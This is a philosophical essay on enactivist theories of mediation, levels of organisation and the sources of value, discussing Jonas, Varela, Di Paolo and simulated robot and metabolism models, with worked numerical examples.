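If "more mediation" means more causal steps between a need and the action that meets it, the number of steps depends on how finely one describes the process. "He was hungry, so he ate" has one step, while a muscle cell breaks down glucose in a series of ten reactions, each of which a chemist could divide further. A fair comparison between two systems describes both in the same detail, and at the molecular level even a bacterium's movement toward sugar involves many steps.

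Another layer of mediation could also mean more time and distance between a need and its satisfaction. These are easier to measure, but they can increase without any richer inner life. A seed may lie in dry soil for years before the water it needs arrives, but it doesn't perceive or want water.

Finally, it could mean more freedom in what counts as good. The girl with the ball has much of this freedom, because she invented her own standard for success. Yet she can meet that standard in a few seconds without going anywhere.

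The three therefore don't always occur together, but there is a reason they often do. Di Paolo notes in his review, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, that movement depends on a metabolism that can store energy. An animal with reserves doesn't have to respond to every shortage at once, so it has time for other things. Di Paolo and colleagues similarly observe that play occurs only in species with enough spare energy, time and protection. Reserves make freedom possible but don't guarantee it, since a hibernating bear has large reserves and does very little.

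### What an extra link costs

Each additional link between a need and an action can fail. Suppose that someone is short of water. Sensors in the brain have to register the shortage, the person has to recognise the feeling as thirst and not as hunger or tiredness, and they then have to act on it. If each link is 90 per cent reliable (an invented figure) and the links fail independently, the probability that all three work is:

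0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

The chain passes the signal correctly about 73 per cent of the time. With ten such links, the figure falls to 35 per cent. For a chain of three to be 90 per cent reliable, each link would have to be about 96.5 per cent reliable.

Living things can reduce this loss by checking and trying again. Someone who fails to drink stays thirsty, and may get another chance. If the two attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.271², or about 93 per cent. But checking takes time, and someone with heatstroke may not have enough. The loss is also smaller if the links fail together. If the only thing that ever disrupts them is an illness that disrupts all three, the whole chain is as reliable as a single link. So the multiplication applies to a chain whose links fail independently and that nothing checks or repeats, and it isn't a general law about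 levels.

Jonas recognised that mediation has drawbacks. According to Di Paolo's review, Jonas doubted that the ability to move was an overall gain for animals, because their lives became more precarious as they became freer. But Di Paolo thinks Jonas gradually moves away from this neutral view as he discusses more complex forms of life.

### Signals from below and norms from above

A person consists of organs and cells and also belongs to groups, so both lower and higher levels affect them through intermediaries. An employee who has worked through dinner to finish a report, for example, can't observe the state of their own cells. They rely on a feeling of hunger, which depends partly on gut hormones and partly on when they usually eat, and which worry can mask. Office norms about when people take breaks, what counts as a meal, and whether leaving one's desk lets the others down also affect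 whether they eat. These norms reach the employee indirectly too, through a colleague's glance or the memory of a remark.

The employee has to interpret both bodily signals and social cues, and each can affect how they interpret the other. In an office where everyone stays late, they may take hunger as a test of commitment. If they are hungry enough, they may take a manager's joke as a rebuke. Mediation from above can therefore make bodily signals less reliable, even when nothing is wrong with the body.

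Di Paolo and colleagues say that people who go on a diet, or decide to embrace the pain of a yoga class, set aims for their bodies "like an alien presence". They think this would be impossible without a society that teaches people to observe and control their own behaviour. Froese and Di Paolo (2009), in *Sociality and the life–mind continuity thesis*, argue that the adult ability to see things as detached from one's immediate concerns depends for its existence on relations with other people. If so, a group adds a layer of mediation and has also helped to form the layers within each person, which makes it hard to say how much mediation each level contributes. Jonas's book does not discuss this social side.

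### Levels without extra mediation

The ladder ranks kinds of organism, such as bacteria and foxes, whereas levels of composition are nested within one system, as cells and organs are within a fox. Even if foxes have more mediated lives than bacteria, it doesn't follow that mediation increases from a fox's cells to its organs to the whole fox.

The rungs of the ladder also don't match levels of composition. All the examples on the three lowest rungs are single cells, so a step up the ladder need not add a level of composition. An oak has cells, tissues and organs, as a fox does, yet Jonas considers plants less mediated than animals.

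Composition does add steps between parts and what they need. A bacterium takes sugar directly from the water. A muscle cell depends on the animal getting hungry, finding food and eating it, on the gut digesting it, and on the blood delivering the sugar. But more steps don't always mean a longer wait. The muscle cell stores glucose as glycogen, and the liver releases more glucose into the blood between meals, so the cell may have a steadier supply than a bacterium in water with little sugar. Similarly, a city's water supply puts engineers, pumps and bills between people and the river, but people only have to turn on a tap.

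Some actions bypass the higher parts of a control system. When someone touches a hot pan, a spinal reflex starts to pull the hand away before the person feels pain. The reflex bypasses a rank of control, not a level of composition. The bypass is also incomplete, since people can partly suppress the reflex to avoid dropping a hot dish.

Habits formed through practice shorten the path from perception to action. A learner driver has to recall what the instructor said about junctions, while an experienced driver slows down without thinking about it. In Donaldson's terms, the task has moved from the line mode to the point mode. The driver has as many levels of composition as before but deliberates less between seeing the junction and braking. The instructor's lessons and the traffic laws still shape what the driver does. Habit can also reduce freedom, as when someone sets out for the shops on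 a Sunday and drives towards work instead.

These cases show that a level does not have to add mediation. It is still plausible that added levels often create places where something can block, delay or reinterpret a signal, but one has to trace the particular path to find out whether they do.

### Whether humans belong at the top

The ladder may also be biased as a ranking of organisms. In *Projection or encounter*, Hverven and Netland (2021) object that Jonas equates more mediation with more freedom and recognises only kinds of mediation that humans have. Metabolism, emotion, movement and image-making all occur in people, and Jonas thinks people have them most completely, so other organisms appear to be humans with something missing. Jonas suggested that one might have to define other kinds of being by "progressive ontological subtraction" from the human.

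Hverven and Netland's counterexample is an eagle, which flies with its own wings. Aeroplanes and hang-gliders give humans only a vague idea of this freedom, but Jonas's scheme counts flight as movement, along with walking and running. Hverven and Netland call this a "denial of difference". The example is even stronger if mediation means distance between need and satisfaction, because an eagle can spot and reach prey more than a kilometre away and so ranks above a person on foot. The case for putting humans at the top depends mainly on their freedom in what counts as good.

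Jonas's defenders can say that he starts from humans only as a method. *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* (2013) describes how he followed his teacher Martin Heidegger in working from the complex to the elementary, on the view that humans reveal most clearly what nature is. This explains why he starts with humans, but it doesn't justify using their abilities as the standard for judging everyone else's.

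Hverven and Netland find the beginnings of a better reply in a manuscript that Jonas wrote before *The Phenomenon of Life*. There he describes how people recognise life, for example by tickling a lizard with a stalk of grass to see whether it moves, or by watching a sapling for several days to see whether it grows. As Hverven and Netland read him, people in such cases see likeness, which involves difference as well as sameness. An account based on such encounters could allow for abilities that humans lack, but Hverven and Netland think that Jonas relied too heavily on sameness to develop one.

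One can also keep the ladder without treating it as a scale of freedom. In his review, Di Paolo says Jonas's transitions can be understood either as life going beyond its earlier forms or as specialisations that still rely on them. If they are specialisations, the ladder shows which abilities depend on which. Hunting at a distance requires a metabolism that stores energy, and a self-image requires the ability to form images. An eagle's flight and a human's image-making can then be different developments of animal life, and the ladder doesn't imply that either animal is freer. This version gives up Jonas's claim that freedom increases with mediation and is greatest in humans.

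## Where the values of each level come from

A theory of value has to explain how a goal can matter to someone when it meets no bodily need. For example, a girl who has bounced a ball nine times in a row may care about the tenth bounce, though her body doesn't need it. Her goal might ultimately come from the needs of her metabolism, or a game or habit might give rise to values of its own. Which account is right affects how we should understand conflicts between levels. If every value comes from metabolism, a person who damages their heart by overworking for an ideal has misjudged what is good for them. If values have several sources, the overwork can be good by one standard and bad by another without anyone having made a mistake.

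### Value as an effect on viability

Di Paolo and colleagues define the value of a situation as the degree to which it affects whether a precarious, self-sustaining process stays viable. Such a process must also generate an identity, meaning that its parts maintain one another, as a cell's membrane and enzymes do, and so form a recognisable unit. Identity in this sense has nothing to do with personality or self-awareness. Under this definition, nothing is good or bad in itself. For example, seawater keeps a cod alive but kills a goldfish, because the two fish regulate their salt differently.

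The usual example of such a process is autopoiesis, the self-production of a living cell. *Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997) describes a simulation of it that Varela and two colleagues published in 1974. Particles of raw material and a few catalysts move at random over a grid. The catalysts turn raw material into links, which join into chains and eventually decay. Sometimes a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst. Raw material can pass through the ring, but the catalyst can't and loose links rarely do, so new links collect inside and fill the gaps that decay leaves. The ring would fall apart without raw material, so raw material has value for it under the definition. The definition doesn't require feeling, wanting or even behaviour.

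### Built-in and self-generated values

A more familiar explanation of value is evolutionary. Animals that liked sweet food got more energy and left more offspring, so their descendants inherit a liking for sweetness. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, note that most work that explains meaning through biological norms still derives those norms from effects that natural selection favoured. On that view, a heart ought to pump because pumping helped earlier hearts to spread.

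Di Paolo and colleagues object to the idea that evolution has built values into organisms as a kind of genetic instruction. Suppose one such instruction amounts to "food is good" and a mutation changes it to "poison is good". If the instruction determined what was good for the organism, poison would be good for the mutant even while killing it, which they find absurd. Poison could become good for the organism only if the organism changed so much that it thrived on it, in which case it would be food rather than poison.

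A defender of built-in values can accept that the mutation makes the organism seek the wrong thing. The argument shows that what an organism is drawn to can differ from what is good for it, but inheritance may still explain most of what organisms are drawn to. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that members of a species share norms, such as the value of water, but deny that any single gene or brain structure produces those norms. They also explore this claim with simulated robots.

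Their example of drug dependence is more persuasive. During a long illness, a patient takes larger and larger doses of a drug. Eventually the patient survives doses that would kill most people, and would die without the drug, so its value to the body has reversed. Alcohol can have a similar effect. It dampens brain activity, and after months of heavy drinking the brain compensates by becoming more excitable. If the drinker suddenly stops, the extra excitability remains and can cause fatal seizures. Evolution may explain why brains compensate, but explaining why this person now needs alcohol requires looking at how their body has changed.

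The example also shows that the definition must specify an alternative for comparison and a period of time. For a dependent drinker, having a drink may be better than stopping overnight, but it is worse than gradual, supervised withdrawal, and continued drinking keeps damaging the liver.

The evolutionary and enactive accounts disagree most clearly about new foods and about reproduction. In 1975, Japanese researchers reported bacteria from a nylon factory's waste water that could digest by-products of nylon manufacture, chemicals that had hardly existed before the twentieth century. On the enactive definition, these chemicals were food for the first bacterium that could live on them, before selection had favoured the ability to digest them. Pacific salmon are a harder case for the enactive account. Selection has favoured spawning, but the salmon stop eating on the way to their spawning grounds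 and die soon after they spawn. An enactivist must say either that spawning is bad for the salmon, because it ends their own viability, or that it is good for some other self-sustaining process, such as the lineage. Varela treats reproduction as an addition to the basic organisation of life, which leaves the problem open.

### The case for a single source

Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, connected autopoiesis with Hans Jonas's philosophy of metabolism. Di Paolo and colleagues find a stronger thesis in a later work by Weber, that all value ultimately comes from metabolism. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

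1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps producing itself, and it may fail to do so at any time.
2. Its activity therefore has a basic purpose, which is to maintain its own identity.
3. Other things matter to the organism because of their effect on that purpose.
4. So whatever has value for the organism gets that value from metabolism.

Weber and Varela defend the first three steps and call the "Yes!" to continued existence the mother-value of all values. In *Feeling the signs*, Weber (2002) similarly argues, following Jonas, that an organism affirms itself simply by continuing to exist, because it could always cease to.

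Whether the second step follows from the first is disputed, but the last step is doubtful even if the others are sound. Metabolism may be the first source of value without being the only one. French developed from Latin, but nobody checks a French sentence against Latin grammar to decide whether it is correct. Similarly, the standards of a game could have developed from bodily needs but no longer depend on them.

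Weber and Varela's own account of animals also complicates the single-source view. They say that a multicellular organism inherits its autonomy through the identity its nervous system gives it, and is not simply a larger self-producing cell. On this account, an animal's point of view depends on more than its cells' metabolism. It is unclear what this implies for an oak, which is multicellular but has no nervous system.

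### Varela's mesh of selves

Elsewhere, Varela divides the organism further. In an interview, Varela (1996), in *The Emergent Self*, calls organisms "a mesh of virtual selves". The selves are virtual because one can't locate them in any particular part. His argument has this form:

1. Processes that sustain one another in a closed network generate an identity.
2. Each identity provides a point of view from which events have significance.
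3. A person contains several such networks, including cells, the immune system and the nervous system, and language and society add others.
4. So there are several points of view from which something can be good or bad for a person.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is least secure where the argument most relies on it. Varela argues that defence against invaders can't be all that sustains the immune system, because mice raised without challenges from outside still have normal immune systems. Calling them normal is an overstatement, since mice raised without microbes have working immune systems but lower levels of some antibodies and less developed immune tissue in the gut.

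In the nervous system, the closed network is a loop in which movement changes what an animal senses and sensation guides its next movement. Varela points out that fish, birds, mammals and insects have developed different kinds of colour vision, so the same light can have a different significance for each of them. But a nervous system doesn't produce its own nerve cells the way a cell produces its membrane. A loop of sensing and moving can therefore give light a significance without having a viability of its own, which the definition of value requires. To find values at this level, one would have to find particular patterns of activity that keep themselves going and can also die out.

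The immune and nervous systems are both parts of the body at roughly the same level of composition, like the brain and the heart. The mesh is therefore not a stack of levels either, and a conflict between the two systems is not a conflict between levels.

### What conflicts between values can prove

Di Paolo and colleagues argue from conflicts between values that value has more than one source. If all value came from metabolism, whatever a person valued would serve their metabolism. But some things people value work against it, so at least some value must come from elsewhere.

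They mention a person who takes an overdose in order to die while their body works to keep them alive, an immune system that attacks its own body, and a smoker. But conflict alone does not show that there is more than one source of value. A fever can help the body fight an infection while straining the heart, and both effects matter to the same metabolism. The argument needs cases in which one side of the conflict does not serve metabolism at all.

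Autoimmune disease is a poor example of a conflict between the values of different levels, because it looks more like a malfunction than the pursuit of a separate value. Nobody has shown that attacking the joints helps an immune system persist, and if the disease kills the patient, the immune system dies too.

Smoking is a better case. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that metabolism may explain addiction, but deny that this makes smoking about survival in the way breathing is. A defender of the single source could borrow their drug example and say that a dependent smoker's body has come to need nicotine. However, nicotine withdrawal is rarely dangerous, so the relief a cigarette brings can hardly outweigh the damage to the lungs and arteries. A person who wants to die is the clearest case, because they aim to end their metabolism altogether. The defender may reply that such a person wants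 relief from pain, and that pain evolved to protect the body. That may explain where the motive comes from, but it doesn't make the act good for their metabolism.

The conflicts therefore count against the claim that metabolism sets the standard for every value. They are compatible with the weaker claims that a person needs a living body for anything to have value for them, and that every kind of value developed out of bodily needs. Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, describes a view that fits this result, in which biological, cognitive and social norms are continuous because they all rest on self-maintenance. What maintains itself may be a cell, a way of acting or a social practice.

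Conflicts don't establish this view, though, because the smoker's craving might only be a mistaken preference, like the mutant's taste for poison. To show that the craving reflects a second source of value, one has to find a second process whose viability is at stake.

### Habits and trades as sources of value

*Levels and Norm-Development* (Sepúlveda-Pedro, 2020) explains how enactivists find such a process in habits. When someone coordinates their movements with their surroundings and gets a task done, the success strengthens that way of acting. Ways of acting that support one another form habits. A person's habits together make up what enactivists call a sensorimotor self, whose norms can be unrelated to biological needs.

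A habit of running in the morning is a simple example. Each run keeps the runner fit enough to enjoy the next one, makes six o'clock feel like the time to get up, and gives a friend a reason to wait at the corner. The habit is self-sustaining because running helps to maintain these conditions for more running. It is also precarious. If the running stops for a month, the runner loses fitness, the friend stops coming, and the habit fades. Heavy snow is therefore bad for the habit, even if it is good for the runner's sore knee. A tattoo may last longer than any habit, but nothing is good or bad for it in this sense, because it does nothing to maintain itself.

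Barandiaran and Rama similarly explain a goal as a temporary attractor, a state towards which a person's movements tend for a while. Goals fit together as means and ends, so reaching for the shoes serves getting out of the door, which serves the run. At the widest scale, these goals help maintain the person's whole organisation of sensing and acting. The tenth bounce of the ball could get its value in this way from the game it keeps going.

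Social roles are less straightforward. Sepúlveda-Pedro discusses research on skilled workers such as tailors, who feel dissatisfied with poor work and start correcting it without reflection. The standard behind this feeling is public, since a community of tailors and customers accepts it. The role of tailor does not sustain itself, but the trade does, because well-made suits bring customers back, their orders pay for apprentices, and the apprentices learn the standard. A trade is also precarious, as when most lamplighters lost their work because cities installed electric street lamps.

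A value belongs to a level, rather than merely describing it, if a process at that level can do badly while its parts do well. If every tailor in a town found a better-paid job, the tailors would be better off but the trade would be gone. A trade can also outlast everyone who now works in it. A town's average health only describes the town, because it can't improve unless the residents' health does, and the average doesn't sustain any further process. This test resembles Woodward's requirement that it be possible in principle to set two variables separately before treating one as a cause of the other.

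Even if the trade passes this test, we can still ask whom the value is for. Di Paolo and colleagues raise this question about processes that might not depend on a living organism, and leave it open. When electric lamps arrived, the lamplighters lost their wages and some people missed seeing them at dusk. By the definition, the end of the trade was also a loss for the trade itself, but it is hard to say what that adds beyond the fact that the trade ended.

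### Staying alive and living well

Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that enactive norms can only forbid. If the basic value is persistence, a state is bad when it threatens persistence, and the norms do not rank states that pose no threat. He adds that, on the enactive account, a living system aims only to restore itself, never to become something new, so any improvement after a crisis is luck. He doubts that such norms could explain creativity or enjoyment. The obvious remedy is to add positive norms, but he thinks these may conflict with the idea that an organism sets its own standards.

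*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) offers a partial answer using a model of a very simple metabolism. The metabolism's state depends on how much food it has and on the concentration of molecules that help to make more of themselves. In some states between safety and certain death, the metabolism is running down but more food could still save it. Such a state is worse the larger the smallest increase in food that would bring the metabolism back to safety. Safe states all need no extra food, so the model does not rank them against one another.

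One can rank some of them by their margin of safety. Suppose that two healthy bacteria each have a 20 per cent chance of finding food in any hour. One has reserves for two hours and the other for ten. If r is the number of hours, the chance of finding food in time is:

1 − 0.8ʳ

This is 36 per cent for the first bacterium and about 89 per cent for the second. Both are viable now, but the second is in a better position. In 2025, García and Barandiaran suggested a related change to the theory, in which organisms maximise the variables that support their viability.

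Barrett can accept this ranking and still make his point, because it ranks lives only by how likely they are to continue. It doesn't distinguish between two pianists with equally safe lives, one of whom keeps learning new music while the other plays the same three pieces. Treating piano playing as a self-sustaining process with its own norms doesn't solve the problem, because the difficulty that Barrett finds in organisms recurs at each new level. For example, a pianist who gives up an old technique to learn a better one disrupts a stable habit, so by the standard of persistence the change is bad for the habit.

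Jonas seems to have seen the danger. Weber and Varela quote his remark that the question is not duration as such but "duration of what?" In a passage that Weber translates, Jonas calls the ability to feel, rather than continued existence, the mother-value. If feeling is basic, an enjoyable life can be better than a dull one of the same length. But the theory then covers far fewer things, because it is hard to attribute feeling to a bacterium and harder still to attribute it to a trade.

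### Having a norm and following it

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, conclude that the circular organisation of living things does not by itself justify the language of value, though something else might. A candle flame would go out without oxygen, but nobody says that it values oxygen, and they ask why we should speak differently about organisms. They also point out that Humberto Maturana, who developed the idea of autopoiesis with Varela, accepts the same circular organisation in living things but describes them without purposes or norms.

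In 1997 Varela wrote that a cell acts on what it lacks in order to keep its identity, but that this implied no teleology, or real purpose. Five years later, he and Weber used the same definition of autopoiesis to argue that purpose is essential to organisms. Their main addition was Jonas's appeal to experience, which holds that we know from our own case what it is like to want to go on living, and recognise this in other creatures. That is decent evidence about people and probably about dogs, but much weaker evidence about a cell.

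Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo object on different grounds, drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. They think dispositions explain some living processes better than norms do. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, and a lump that fails to dissolve has not made a mistake. They also find it paradoxical to attribute norms to agents that don't belong to a society, because if a solitary agent set its own norm, whatever it did would seem to count as correct. This is a good reason not to say that a bacterium obeys rules. It threatens the thin notion of value less, because the bacterium doesn't determine what keeps it alive. If it swims towards saccharin and starves, it has failed, whether or not anyone could accuse it of an error.

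However, things can be good or bad for a system that can't respond to the difference. High levels of radiation are bad for people, but people can't sense them. A minimal account of normative behaviour therefore has to explain how value guides what a system does now, not only why its behaviour happens to help it. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the metabolism determines what is good for the system, while a separate mechanism moves it towards food. The metabolism has no influence on the movement, so the system moves towards what is good for it without responding to whether it is good.

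Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues have studied a physical system that looks more responsive. They put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and apply a high voltage. Within a minute, the beads gather into a branching tree that carries current to the edge of the dish. The tree repairs itself when damaged, moves towards sources of charge and changes shape to get round obstacles. These changes tend to make the system dissipate energy faster, which usually also preserves the tree. But the experimenters set much of what makes this tendency useful, including the voltage and the size of the dish.

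The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposes a model, the autogen, in which more of the control lies inside the system. Some molecules speed up one another's production and, as a by-product, make pieces that assemble into a shell. The shell keeps the molecules together, and if it breaks, they can make pieces for a new one. Each process stops the other from running down. The autogen does little beyond rebuilding itself, and its range of responses is much narrower than the tree's.

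The three systems suggest two reasonable conditions for behaviour to be guided by value. First, the system must respond to something that roughly tracks its own viability, even if only a proxy such as sugar concentration. Second, the processes that keep the system going must also control that response. A bacterium meets both conditions if the state of its metabolism affects how it swims. The morning runner's habit may also meet them, if missing a run makes the runner restless enough to go running again. A trade meets them only through its members, who may turn down bad work for their own reasons.

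A liver cell meets these conditions only in part, because hormones from elsewhere in the body control much of what it does. Saying that it wants oxygen is a metaphor, but a lack of oxygen can be literally bad for it, if "bad" means only that the cell is losing its ability to maintain itself. A person's commitments can be bad for their cells in that sense, but it doesn't follow that the cells mind or that anyone has wronged them.

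## The argument that higher-level values can destabilise lower-level agents

Di Paolo and colleagues ask what happens when a process that depends on a living body, as a habit does, has values that conflict with those of the body's metabolism. They leave the question open. One answer is that the process can damage the agents that support it, and the argument for this answer has four premises:

1. The higher level has values of its own. Some process at that level can do well or badly, and what is good for it isn't simply whatever is good for its parts.
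2. The higher level can steer its parts.
3. What serves the higher level can harm the parts over the relevant period.
4. Feedback from the parts is too weak or too late to prevent the harm.

If all four premises are true of the same levels over the same period, the higher level can destabilise its parts, which means moving them towards or past the limits of their viability. The argument does not establish that this usually happens. Someone determined to finish a long walk in new shoes may satisfy the first three premises, but if the pain makes them stop before a blister becomes infected, the fourth is false and the harm stays small.

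### Which premises are in dispute

Philosophers disagree most about the first premise. Heras-Escribano and colleagues deny that self-sustaining processes have norms of their own, and Weber traces all value back to metabolism. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It treats agency as a matter of degree, so that a group of cells may have little autonomy as a whole but still act strongly as a unit in some interactions with its surroundings. On that view, a higher level may have values of its own in some respects but not in others.

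*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) illustrates the first premise with a simulated robot. The robot's controller records what its sensors and motors were doing at particular moments and how they were changing. When the robot returns to a similar state, the records of similar states push its motors to change as they did before. Each record gradually loses its influence but regains some whenever the robot comes back to that state. Egbert and Barandiaran compare this to a path across a field, which stays clear of grass only as long as people keep walking on it.

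They first trained the robot to approach a light. It kept doing so for longer than the training records could have lasted without reinforcement, so the behaviour was preserving the conditions for its own repetition. In another experiment, they skipped the training and started with 5,000 randomly generated records. The robot settled into a few repeated movements, all of which kept it near the light. Other sets of random records led to habits that kept the robot away from the light, although nothing in the model rewarded either result.

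Egbert and Barandiaran say that habits can benefit or harm their "host", but these experiments do not show harm. The robot uses no energy and cannot die, so being near the light is neither good nor bad for it. The model does support the claim that a pattern of behaviour can keep itself going without serving any need of the system that performs it.

The second premise is compatible with Craver and Bechtel's view that no causation runs between a whole and its parts. It requires only that changing the state of the whole makes a regular difference to the parts, and Craver and Bechtel allow for this through ordinary causes within a level. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes an example from newts. In cross-section, a tubule in a newt's kidney normally consists of eight to ten cells. When experimenters produce newts whose cells have extra copies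 of the genome, the cells are larger and fewer of them form the same structure. If the cells are big enough, a single cell bends round on itself to enclose the channel.

Pezzulo and Levin take this as evidence that the cells are collectively pursuing an anatomical goal far larger than any a single cell could pursue. A sceptic could still explain it by local signals between cells, as with the two-headed flatworms. Either way, what a cell does depends on what the tubule still lacks. Pezzulo and Levin also say that a body has to work continually to keep its parts aligned with its large-scale goals, because the parts change.

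The third premise would be false as a general law. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) reports an argument by McMillen and Levin that a collective can change its components' conditions so that they work more efficiently. The blood supply does this for a muscle cell. Lewis and Cañamero, in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, found a similar benefit in a robot that had to survive in its environment. They gave it several types of pleasure, some connected with satisfying its physiological needs and some not. Even the pleasure unconnected with those needs improved the robot's viability and made its behaviour more flexible. So a value that doesn't come from a bodily need may still be good for the body, and anyone who uses the third premise has to show the harm in the particular case.

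Whether the fourth premise is true also depends on the case. Egbert and Barandiaran mention a classic finding about rats that have learned routes to several sources of water. A rat that is short of salt takes the route it knows best rather than the one to the saltiest water, so the shortage doesn't affect its choice. Psychologists used to attribute such habits to a separate brain system that doesn't respond to the results of an action. More recent work suggests that this system and the one for goal-directed action are more closely integrated, so the feedback in such cases may be weak rather than absent.

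### An energy store

A small model with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that a lower-level agent has an energy store of 80 units and stops being viable if the store falls to 20. It takes in 5 units at every step. The higher level makes it spend 8, because whatever keeps the higher level going depends on that activity. After t steps, the store is:

E = 80 + 5t − 8t = 80 − 3t

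Without feedback, the store reaches 20 at step 20. Suppose the higher level cuts spending to 5 in response to a signal that the store has fallen to 50, which happens at step 10. If the cut takes effect d steps after the signal, the store has by then fallen to 50 − 3d, which is above 20 only if d is less than 10.

| Cut in spending | Delay after the store reaches 50 | Store when the cut takes effect | Result |
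|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Reaches 20 at step 20 |
| From 8 to 5 | None | 50 | Stays at 50 |
| From 8 to 5 | 9 steps | 23 | Stays at 23 |
| From 8 to 5 | 10 steps | 20 | Already at the limit |
| From 8 to 7 | None | 50 | Reaches 20 at step 25 |

The last two rows show late feedback and weak feedback. In one, the higher level makes a large enough cut, but too late. In the other, it responds at once but cuts so little that the agent lasts only five steps longer than it would with no feedback.

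An agent can also survive without recovering. After a delay of nine steps, the store stays at 23 because income only matches spending, and the agent would not survive a single unexpected loss of 3 units. To refill the store, the higher level would have to cut spending below 5.

Misreading the signal has the same effect as delay. If worry or coffee makes the store seem 15 units fuller than it is, the higher level doesn't detect a problem until the store has fallen to 35. The cut must then take effect in fewer than five steps. The same limit applies if the reading is accurate but the higher level spends 11 units a step rather than 8, because the store then falls from 50 to 20 twice as fast. A higher level that spends more therefore needs faster feedback.

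In the model, income is constant and the agent fails at a fixed limit. In real bodies, exhaustion often reduces income, for instance when someone is too tired to cook. This would shorten the permissible delay.

The simulated metabolism in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* gives a more realistic picture of what it means for help to come too late. Let A be the concentration of the molecules that help to make more of themselves, and F the concentration of food. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, A changes at the rate:

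0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The first term is the production of new molecules from food, the second is the reverse reaction and the third is decay. If F stays at 1.4, A settles at 7.57 if it starts above 1.76 and falls to zero if it starts lower. If F stays at 1, A falls to zero wherever it starts.

Suppose food drops from 1.4 to 1 for a healthy metabolism with A at 7.57. By the formula, A falls to 1.76 after about 5.3 units of time. The metabolism recovers if food returns to 1.4 before then, but runs down if food returns later, even though it is still working when the food arrives. A larger increase in food might still save it, but Barandiaran and Egbert point out that the rate at which food can increase may be limited, for example by how much a cell's membrane lets through. Beyond some point, no possible increase can save the agent, though it may not die until some time later. They call the states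 beyond that point terminal.

### The robot that learned to avoid the light

Both models depend on a signal from below keeping its meaning. Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, showed how it can lose that meaning. They were testing the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's proposal that evolution has equipped brains with value systems. These are groups of nerve cells that respond when things are going well and strengthen the connections that produced what the animal has just done. A value system for reaching, for example, becomes active when the hand gets close to its target.

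Rohde and Di Paolo simulated a robot with two wheels and two light sensors, each of which is either on or off. They used artificial evolution to select small neural networks that could make the robot approach a series of lights and use one neuron to signal how well the approach was going. In the network they analysed, this neuron's output was about 0 when neither sensor or only the right one detected the light, about 0.5 when both did, and about 0.8 when only the left one did.

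Seeing a light on the left means success because of how the robot moves. It turns right until its left sensor detects the light, then approaches with the light always in range of the left sensor and repeatedly passing in and out of range of the right one. When it arrives, it circles anticlockwise, so only the left sensor stays on. For a robot that moves this way, the signal tracks the distance to the light well, although neither sensor measures distance.

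Rohde and Di Paolo then let the signal guide further changes to the robot. They kept the signalling neuron fixed, but let the strengths of the three connections between sensors and motors evolve, selecting for a high signal rather than for reaching the light. Evolution stood in for learning within a lifetime. The robot's performance soon deteriorated, even though the connections had changed only slightly, and after 50 generations it was avoiding the light. It moved in a large circle around the light, keeping it on the left, which produces a high signal from far away as easily as from close by.

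Semantic drift, in this argument, is a loop in which a signal alters behaviour, the altered behaviour changes what the signal indicates, and the signal then alters the behaviour again. Something similar could happen to a person who judges a day's work by how tired they feel in the evening. As long as they sleep normally, tiredness is a fair guide to effort. If they begin to aim for tiredness itself, they can achieve it by going to bed late instead of working hard, and it no longer shows how much they worked.

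The drift was fast because the signal depended on small details of the robot's movements. In a further experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo started with robots that were already good at finding lights and evolved their ability to produce the signal. In some runs the robots' movement strategy was fixed, and in others it could continue to evolve. On average, the robots with a fixed strategy were better both at finding lights and at judging their own success. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, because the other robots could adjust their movements to make the signal more accurate.

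The study is relevant to the fourth premise because it shows another way feedback can fail. A strong, prompt signal can still mislead the system if it no longer indicates what it used to. The study gives weaker support to the argument as a whole, because the signalling neuron is one part of the network, not a higher level of composition, and the robot doesn't need light to survive. The robot only got worse at a task the experimenters had set.

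A defender of value systems can reply that a signal with a fixed meaning would not have drifted. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that this works for robots with rigid wiring and a narrow range of behaviour, but doubt that a living body, which constantly replaces its material, could keep any wiring so rigid. That seems too pessimistic, since some bodily signals are very stable. Throughout life, rising carbon dioxide in the blood makes people breathe harder. Even this response, however, often weakens in people whose lung disease has kept their carbon dioxide high for years.

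### The robot that adapted to swapped sensors

The other robot study has a more hopeful result. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo (2000) simulated robots whose neurons each had a normal range of activity. When a neuron's activity left this range, its connections changed until the activity returned to it. The design follows the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who built a machine in the 1940s that altered its own settings at random until its variables were stable. Di Paolo evolved the robots to approach lights while keeping their neurons within range.

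Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, a change they had never encountered during their evolution. According to *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with* (2010), this was a minimal version of Taylor's 1962 experiment, in which a person adapted to spectacles that distorted their vision. At first the robots moved away from the lights. In most cases this failure pushed neurons out of their normal range, which triggered changes in their connections. After a long period of poor performance, the robots approached lights again. They also recovered when he drastically changed the strength of their sensors or motors.

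This robot has levels in the compositional sense, because its neurons make up the network that controls its behaviour. Influence also runs in both directions, since moving the wrong way changes what the robot senses, which disturbs its neurons, and the disturbed neurons change how it moves. The fourth premise is false here because feedback from below is eventually strong enough to correct the behaviour. The neurons in Rohde and Di Paolo's robot had no limits of their own, so nothing inside it opposed the drift. The two robots differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that self-regulating neurons made the difference.

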